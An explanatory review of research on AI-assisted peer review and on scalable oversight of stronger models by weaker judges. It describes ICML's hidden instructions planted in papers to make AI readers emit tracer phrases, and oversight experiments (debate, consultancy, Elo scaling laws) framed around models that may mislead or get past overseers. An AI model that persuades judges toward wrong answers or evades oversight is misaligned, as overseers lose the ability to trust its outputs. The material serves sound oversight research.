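The models agreed with a scientist about as often as another scientist did. This is less impressive for correctness, because both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms. They both rejected 36 and split over the other 129. A grader that accepted everything would therefore have agreed with the average scientist 89% of the time, more often than any of the models or the second scientist did. Cohen's kappa between the two scientists was only 0.28. When one of them called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 36% of the time.

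The 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected make a better test. GPT-5.4 rejected 23 of them, along with 41 of the 743 that both scientists had accepted. If it had picked those 64 at random, only about three would have come from the 36, so it did much better than chance. But an editor who used it to filter these criticisms would have discarded more good ones than bad ones. For example, GPT-5.4 rejected Gemini's good criticism about the health-monitoring patch, reasoning that the authors might have used a different program in their experiments.

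In Kim and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 accepted 10 of the 25 bad criticisms written by AI reviewers and 3 of the 11 written by people. With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance. They conclude that GPT-5.4 favoured criticisms written by AI, because 10 of the 13 bad criticisms it accepted came from AI reviewers, but AI reviewers had written 25 of the 36 bad criticisms.

Models can match scientists on significance even though the most common complaint about AI reviewers is that they misjudge it, because scientists disagree about significance so often that a grader could regularly misjudge field norms and still score close to 60%. The models also agreed with one another far more than with any scientist, which suggests that they share a standard of their own. As part of it, they seem to treat any problem with a headline number as serious. One battery study reported that slightly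 more charge came out of a cell than had gone in. An AI reviewer from the GPT family objected, and GPT-5.4 graded the objection as significant. Both scientists considered it insignificant, and Kim and colleagues explain that specialists know such readings as a quirk of the measurement.

The shared standard also seems lenient. Kim and colleagues used a model grader to build PeerReview Bench, an automatic test based on 78 of the papers. On that test, 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 60% when the scientists rated them. The figures were 75% and 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53% and 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models wrote new reviews for the test, but they used the same instructions, so the change of reviews is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. The grader's instructions probably contributed, since they count almost any criticism that would improve a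 paper as significant. A developer who relied on this test could greatly overestimate how good specialists would find a model's reviews.

The test also measures what share of the human reviewers' best points a model raises. Claude Opus 4.5 raised 38% and the newer GPT-5.4 raised 27%, which Kim and colleagues describe as well below the human ceiling. But no human reviewer has taken the test, and one human raises only about 26% of another's points. Half the papers have at least eight of these best points, so a model limited to five criticisms would be unlikely to cover them all.

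### Finding errors that are known to be there

Researchers can avoid relying on specialists' ratings by using papers with known errors. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four current models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading science and medical journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, with rates ranging from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. An editor can't use a model that always asks for major changes to identify which papers need them. Hamroun then added one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, to each article. Individual models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

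The models' harsh verdicts are weaker evidence against them than the flaws they missed, because publication in *Nature* or *Science* does not prove that a paper is sound, as the arsenic paper showed. The planted flaws are known to be flaws, but no human reviewers read the same altered articles, so we can't tell whether 60.5% is poor.

Engineers at Google found many more mistakes in mathematics and computer science papers by making a model work longer. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 26 papers with 29 mistakes in equations or proofs, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the mistakes (55.2%) when it read each paper once. The Google tool, which uses the same model, found 26 of the mistakes (89.7%). It divides the paper into parts, spends more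 effort on the harder ones, and then combines the reports and checks them with a web search. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim that the main theorem depended on when it read the paper once, while the tool constructed a counterexample.

The mistakes were already public, so the model may have read about some of them in training, but that would have helped the single reading too. The improvement from 16 to 26 is therefore good evidence that a model can miss errors it would recognise if it searched more thoroughly. More effort should also help with overlooked equations and missing headings. It is less likely to help with field norms, because a reviewer with the wrong idea of what CERN publishes would only become more certain that the values were missing.

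A high detection rate can also come with many false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten runs, someone would have to check about 100 suggestions to find one real error. They designed their tool to avoid this but report no false-alarm rate for the 26 papers. When authors at two computer-science conferences tried a version built on an earlier model, over 90% of those who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful. But only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

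Planted errors also have a weakness, because whoever plants them decides what kinds of error the test contains. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) built a larger test of 713 cases by having language models insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Models may be especially good at noticing the kinds of errors that models produce. Planted errors and retracted proofs probably don't test whether a reviewer knows which flaws a field tolerates, since everyone agrees that these errors are serious.

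### Who judges the whole review

Studies that compare whole reviews have reached conflicting results, perhaps because the judges knew the papers to different degrees. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that on every measure they could construct, AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors and an AI model compared the reviews without knowing who had written them, and both chose the AI's far more often than not.

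In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects to both kinds of judge. ChatGPT, the AI judge, may favour another model's review because the two reason in similar ways. The editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so in his view they could not assess a review's scientific depth. Kim's scientists, who worked in the papers' own subfields and checked every criticism, preferred the best human review to GPT-5.2's about half the time, which gives Li some support. But King and Worthington used different papers, and their AI reviews came from a version of Claude Opus, so the judges may not explain why the two studies' results differ.

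Comparisons at individual journals are also split. King and Worthington cite one study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They cite another at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated the AI-written reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which.

Authors know their papers best. In a study Li cites, they rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, but authors at the AAAI-26 conference preferred AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred human ones. Li concedes that authors may favour whichever review asks them to do less. Their replies to single criticisms may be more informative than their ratings. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI review, describes a system that learns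 from such replies which comments are valid and which ones authors can act on. But an author who wants a paper accepted will often make a harmless change that a reviewer asks for, even when the reviewer is wrong.

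## AI review in use at conferences and journals

The AAAI-26 authors who preferred AI reviews took part in the first trial of AI review across a whole conference. AAAI is a large artificial-intelligence conference, which received over 30,000 submissions that year, about twice as many as the year before. Between August and November 2025, all 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and what participants thought of it.

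The AI's task was to find faults and suggest improvements. It gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read both the AI and human reviews, and they still made the decisions.

### How the AAAI system reviewed a paper

The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess each paper in five stages. It first checked whether the evidence supported the paper's main claims, and then whether the writing was clear. In the third stage it examined the experiments and statistics, and in the fourth it checked equations, proofs and algorithms. It could run code in both of these stages. In the fifth, it compared the paper with published work and could search the web. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

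Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per review, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The organisers inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before running the rest. A second model then screened the finished reviews for offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and the organisers read every review it flagged. The second model did not have access to the papers, so it could not detect false criticisms.

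Biswas and colleagues tested whether the five stages helped by having a model insert 783 flaws into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The table compares how many of the flaws the system found with how many were found by a single request for a review.

| Kind of flaw | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Main claims | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
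| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system did worst on flaws of significance. The stage devoted to them found 53%, but GPT-5 left some of these out of the final review. The test has the usual weakness of planted errors, since one OpenAI model planted the flaws and another looked for them. Biswas and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate.

### Who answered the AAAI survey

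Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead, 0.67 points, was on identifying technical errors accurately. They also led on raising new points (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors of their own and include unhelpful suggestions.

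The AI reviews could have both caught more errors and made more of their own, because a review that makes many technical claims has more chances to be right or wrong. The survey can't show how often each happened. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025), an information page for participants, gave the aim as comparing the reviews' usefulness and factual accuracy, but a questionnaire measures only what people believe about accuracy. An author who agrees that the AI found a mistake in his own paper is fairly believable, because he has no reason to want it to be true, but he can't report mistakes that both he and the AI missed.

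Answering was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews the AI had written. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers. They supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall scores compare different mixes of respondents. If authors judge any review of their own work more harshly than committee members do, this imbalance alone would make the human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues also compared the two kinds of review within each group, and committee members preferred the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

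Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. This could mean they kept their own judgment, or that they ignored good criticisms. Every paper had an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved the conference's decisions.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. The 45 scientists who rated individual criticisms for Kim, Yoon and colleagues similarly complained that AI reviewers did not know a field's norms.

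### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR

A year earlier, the machine-learning conference ICLR had used AI to criticise the reviews instead of the papers. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Their system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It posted comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

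One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of AI models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. However, Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to favour longer reviews, and they chose these cases from reviews that adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The 89% therefore applies only to reviews that adopted most of the suggestions, and most reviewers who received feedback made no revisions.

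The effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody measured whether the revised criticisms were more often correct. The system seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the passage the reviewer had missed.

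### What reviewers did when ICML banned AI

At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, the organisers tested two rules on reviewers' use of AI models. One banned them altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either rule and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban.

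The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where the organisers allowed AI. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, rated those reviews very slightly higher, and the extra length seemed to explain about half of the difference in ratings.

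Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes these results harder to interpret. In a sample of reviews of the papers moved to the ban, Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified only 59% as written by a person, compared with 37% for papers under the looser rule. If those figures are right, the ban changed the way about one in five reviews were written. The effect of AI on the score in such a review could be about five times the difference between the two groups. Given the size of the trial, that effect was still probably less than a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that the help reviewers chose to get from AI did not change scores much. We can conclude little from it about reviews in which the AI does the judging, because the looser rule prohibited that too.

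The organisers also hid instructions in each paper under the ban to detect reviewers who broke it. The instructions told any AI model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its output. The phrases came from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. This check identified 398 reviewers who were also authors, and ICML rejected 497 of their own submissions.

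It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. But in an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, even though the organisers had excluded everyone they had caught. Under the looser rule, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, such as asking the AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. One reviewer wrote that they were sometimes "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

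Three-quarters of the reviewers who used AI believed it had improved their reviews. The area chairs' ratings suggest that the improvement was tiny, but the chairs rated how good the reviews seemed and did not check the criticisms. Only about 1,500 of the nearly 20,000 eligible people answered the survey, and reviewers with top awards were overrepresented, so other reviewers may have broken the rules more often.

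Nearly half of the area chairs who answered had also used AI, and ICML had given them no rules about it. Of those who described how they used it, 46% had it combine the views of different reviewers. That step involves deciding which criticisms matter most, so AI may have affected the decision more directly there than through the reviews.

### Rules at conferences and journals

Most venues permit less AI use in peer review than AAAI tried. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) surveys the reviewer rules at 111 leading venues as of May 2026.

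| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No rule | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI review | 1 | 1 |

AAAI and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* were the two venues that ran their own AI review. Among medical journals that allowed some use, the main concern was confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 prohibited reviewers from uploading the manuscript. Elsevier, a large publisher, similarly lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they have written but forbids them to give it the manuscript, as Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*. A reviewer who follows this rule cannot have AI check the paper's statistics, which is one of the things it does best.

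Rules also have to deal with people who hide their use of AI. PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, now expects humans to write all reviews. Sansing (2026) reports in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site's staff had seen reviews that seemed to be undeclared AI work, and reviewers who declared their AI use properly but published many reviews very quickly.

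### Which tasks organisers have given to AI

The recent trials differ mainly in what the AI does, since people keep the decision in all of them.

| Conference | AI's task | Who kept the decision | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Criticise submitted reviews | Reviewers, over their own reviews | Randomised trial |
| AAAI-26 | Review papers without scoring them | Senior committee members | Survey and planted flaws |
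| ICML 2026 | Explain papers and polish reviews | Reviewers and chairs | Randomised trial of two rules |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Help reviewers, with or without structured guidance | Reviewers, over their own reviews | Randomised trial |
| EMNLP 2026 | Write reviews that only authors see | Reviewers and chairs | Comparison of several AI systems |
| CHI 2027 | Check submissions, match reviewers, flag possible early rejections | Chairs | Pilot |

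The NeurIPS trial may be the most informative about how reviewers come to rely on AI. NeurIPS planned to record all exchanges between participating reviewers and the AI, and to have area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers had help. At EMNLP, a conference on language processing, authors see the AI reviews only after they have replied to the human reviewers, so the AI cannot influence the discussion. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) lists factual accuracy among the things the study compares.

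CHI, a conference on how people use computers, has been the most cautious. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (2026), Cox, Tang and colleagues promise that people will make every consequential decision. They add that promising a "human in the loop" is not enough, and that the organisers must also say who sees the AI's output and what happens when a person disagrees with it.

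AI could check code, statistics and proofs while people judge how important the work is. This division of labour fits the strengths and weaknesses that the 45 scientists described, and the AAAI respondents' comments are consistent with it, but none of these trials has tested it directly. The AAAI system checked technical details, but it also reviewed significance, and the human reviewers still did full reviews. In *Position*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter separation, in which people and AI have distinct roles and supervise each other without collaborating, but they report no experiment testing it.

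Organisers could test this division by giving some reviewers an AI report on a paper's technical details and others no report. If they also planted flaws in volunteers' papers, they could count how many each group caught. They would also need to watch for reviewers who stopped checking the details themselves, since nobody would then catch a flaw that the AI missed.

The evidence is stronger for leaving scores to people. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5, the model behind the AAAI system, score 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. Its scores averaged 6.8 out of 10, while the human reviewers' averaged 4.3. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, so GPT-5 partly agreed with the reviewers about which papers were better. But it scored accepted papers only 0.9 points higher than rejected ones, compared with 1.5 points for the human reviewers. Two open models gave even higher scores, which were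 almost unrelated to the human ones. An editor who used such scores without adjusting them would accept far too many papers.

### Too many papers and too few careful reviewers

Supporters of AI review point first to the shortage of reviewers. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions reports that the language-processing conference ACL drew over 17,000 submissions in its latest cycle, up from about 10,000 in the one before. The post also describes a "review death spiral" in which authors have more reason to submit sloppy papers as reviewing gets less reliable, because they might get lucky, and reviewers then have even more to read.

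Human reviewing was unreliable before the surge, as the two NeurIPS experiments showed. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite another experiment at a machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a deliberately inserted flaw. Cox and colleagues point to published conference papers with references that did not seem to match any real publication. Human reviewers had passed those papers, and a detection company found the references later. These failures are a strong argument for giving AI narrow checks that people do badly, but a weaker one for having it write whole reviews. Making reviews easier to produce also might not end the shortage if AI makes papers easier to write.

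Opponents worry that AI will make reviews more alike. AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms far more than people do, although adding one AI to a panel of people seems to reduce variety only slightly. Conferences may still lose variety even if they don't replace any human reviewers. When ICML's reviewers named the AI tools they had used, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made up 91% of the answers. Three reviewers who consult the same model are no longer fully independent, even if each writes their own review. Kim, Deng and colleagues did not measure whether reviews overlapped more where the organisers allowed AI, but they could probably check using the reviews they already have.

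The other worry is that researchers will no longer learn to review. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing. In the ICML survey, 37% of respondents were doctoral students, and some said one purpose of reviewing was to learn about a subfield. Studies of other kinds of work have found that AI help can reduce people's opportunities to develop skills, but none of these peer-review trials followed reviewers long enough to see whether this happens to them.

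Reviewers get so little feedback that writing reviews alone may not teach them much. Newcomers probably learn more about a field's norms from the discussion afterwards, when they see experienced colleagues dismiss faults that had seemed serious or insist on ones that had seemed trivial. Feedback like ICLR's should do the least harm to this learning, because the reviewer still has to read the paper and form an opinion before the AI comments. If AI replaced newcomers in the discussion, conferences would save time at first but later have fewer people who could tell whether a fault the AI had found was important.

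## Experiments in which a weaker judge oversees a stronger expert

An overseer who cannot tell whether a fault is important could ask the system that did the work. The system may be able to tell, but it may also be wrong, or have learned to give answers that overseers like. Researchers have therefore tested ways to get reliable judgments from a strong model that the overseer does not fully trust. If one works, an overseer could make up for missing expertise without spending years among specialists.

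### Sandwiching

To test such a procedure, researchers need a model that knows more than its supervisors and a way to check whether the supervision worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed using tasks on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, a design known as sandwiching. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not get help from experts or consult anything experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result. If the non-experts did badly, the researchers change the procedure and try again.

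Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has read more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and bad advice from strangers. The non-experts would have to get only the good advice from the model without asking a doctor.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could chat with a language model however they liked.

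| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Best human performance (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Some participants asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. But participants also became too confident. On the 84 exam questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right 81% of the time.

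The model was far weaker than current ones. The experiment was also small, with four participants on each task after Bowman and colleagues excluded one who outperformed the model without its help. No experts took part, because the questions came with answer keys. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody overseeing a truly stronger system could do.

The experimental design has remained relevant longer than the numerical results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model. They know less than the model about code but more about what they want the software to do, so a "weaker" judge may be weaker in only some respects.

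### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is consultancy. One strong model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge questions it for a few rounds and then decides. Researchers often tell the consultant which answer to defend and assign the wrong one in half the cases, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer.

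Debate gives the expert an opponent. In the version that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and reply to each other over several rounds. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters. The judge only has to follow the argument where the debaters disagree, not solve the problem. Irving and colleagues assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

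A model-written critique is closer to peer review. One model does the work, the same model or another one lists the work's faults, and the judge checks whether those faults are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites evidence that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. It also cites evidence that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise, so better models don't necessarily make the judge's task easier.

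Weak-to-strong training involves no conversation. A weak supervisor, often a small model, labels many examples. Researchers train a strong model on those labels, mistakes included, and then test it on questions with known answers. The strong model can end up better than its supervisor, because it already knows a good deal about the task and the labels mainly show it what to do. Researchers measure success as the share of the gap it closes:

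(S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and C is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 72% and C is 80%, the strong model has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between W and C, or 60% of the gap.

A supervisor's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but a consistent mistake can look like part of the task. For example, if a supervisor treated every unpublished detail as a serious fault, the strong model might learn to do the same.

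In most early debate experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Short debates did not help the judges in 2022, but longer ones did in 2023 and 2024, partly because the debaters could show them passages they had not seen. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage in 2024, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

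### Debates with human judges

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reported debates in which nobody hid any text from the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments:

- supersonic aircraft
- 3D printing of human organs
- controlled nuclear fusion
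- quantum computers
- civilian spaceflight
- mirror-image molecules
- embryo models grown without sperm or egg
- exascale supercomputers
- images of black holes
- planets around other stars

In one pair, for example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

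Each judge first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether humans had ever built supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose one of the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements over three rounds of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy, one copy defended an assigned statement. Carro and colleagues kept the groups roughly balanced between people with true and false general beliefs.

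Carro and colleagues defined the capability gap by general ability. The human judges were not experts in the topics, and the model judges ranked below Claude Opus 4.5 on public benchmarks. Each judge's first answers showed how much that judge already knew. A gap in general ability is more realistic than one created by hiding a text from the judge, but nobody varied the gap while keeping everything else the same.

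| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultants changed even more minds, but about as often toward the wrong answer as toward the right one, so judges became no more accurate. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a similar result from fact-checking, where a model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

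The debate result is better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges. Guessing by coin toss would match or beat the judges' final score of 53 out of 92 about 9% of the time. The judges had started below 50% because the false statements were plausible and fitted what half of them already believed. Among those with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose wrongly. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but with so few people the nine-point difference could be chance.

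Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. This is weak evidence that they learned anything about the topic beyond the question debated.

After a debate, the more confident judges were right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from two of the debate experiments, 61.3% were right overall, but 74.0% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 were right. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist. Combining judges' votes also helped. When the researchers afterwards put judges into groups of three, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the accuracy after the debates to 65.3%. But judges' accuracy hardly changed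 when they discussed a debate with one another (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models. The table shows results for six of them judging without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
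| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly gained accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped, but not significantly, while Gemma, a very small model, lost a third of its accuracy. Larger panels of model judges were no more accurate than smaller ones, perhaps because copies of one model make the same errors.

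The paper's title overstates how badly the models did. In another condition, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either a true or a false general belief. After debate, GPT-4o improved significantly from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. Models with a false belief still mostly chose the false statement. But they had been told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some may have been obeying the first instruction rather than failing to follow the argument.

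Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 judged these questions correctly 21 percentage points more often than people did after a debate. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. An overseer who wanted to know about supersonic flight would have done better to ask one of the larger models directly. Debate is meant for questions where asking a model directly is not an option, and on those the models would not start at 85% accuracy.

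### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges in May 2026. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree, and both then argued their case. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the results of test programs or with the puzzle's answer.

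They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two values. A judge who approved everything would score 0 for "incorrect", so its average could not exceed 0.5. The table shows how many points higher the judges scored with debate than with open consultancy.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate |
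|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairs, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict after a consultancy, it had checked the solution for itself 67–82% of the time. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%, and the model mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs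 are too few to establish the rule, but the change in the judges' behaviour makes it plausible.

The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and the later rounds added no measurable improvement. A single independent critique therefore helped these judges nearly as much as a full debate, and it takes less work to produce.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Carro and colleagues | Elasky and colleagues |
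|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the true one of two factual statements | Decide whether a solution is correct |
| What judges could check | The arguments, against each other and their own memory | The solution itself |
| Judges | People and eight models | Five models |
| Opponent | Always defended the other statement | Could agree with the solution |
| Comparison | The same judge before the debate | Open consultancy |

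The task probably matters most. A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through the program with that input. If a debater claims that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, though, a judge without that information can only decide whether the claim sounds right. Both studies used Gemini 3 Flash. It solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, so a critic could help it a lot, but it already got 93% of Carro's facts right.

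The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4 looks harmed by debate when its answers afterward are compared with its answers before. Elasky's kind of comparison, between debate and consultancy, shows no harm, since the model was right 78.9% of the time after debate and 76.6% after consultancy.

The human judges' results are harder to explain. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. Gemma may have been too far below, but the people improved even though they were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than most of the model judges were. They may have improved because they started at 41%, which left them more room to do so. They may also be better than a small model at noticing when one side avoids the other's argument.

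### Success as a function of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn the capability gap into a probability. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. The overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

G is the overseer's rating at the game, and H is the rating of the model it oversees. The overseer's probability of winning, p, is one half when the ratings are equal and 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, when the overseer is 400 points behind.

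Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating at a game stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with its general ability, and flattens out once further ability makes no difference. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The design of the game can therefore offset some of the gap in ability. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 300-point lead over an equally able opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. An opponent with 400 more points of general ability than the overseer then leads by only 100 points in the game, and the overseer wins 36% of the time.

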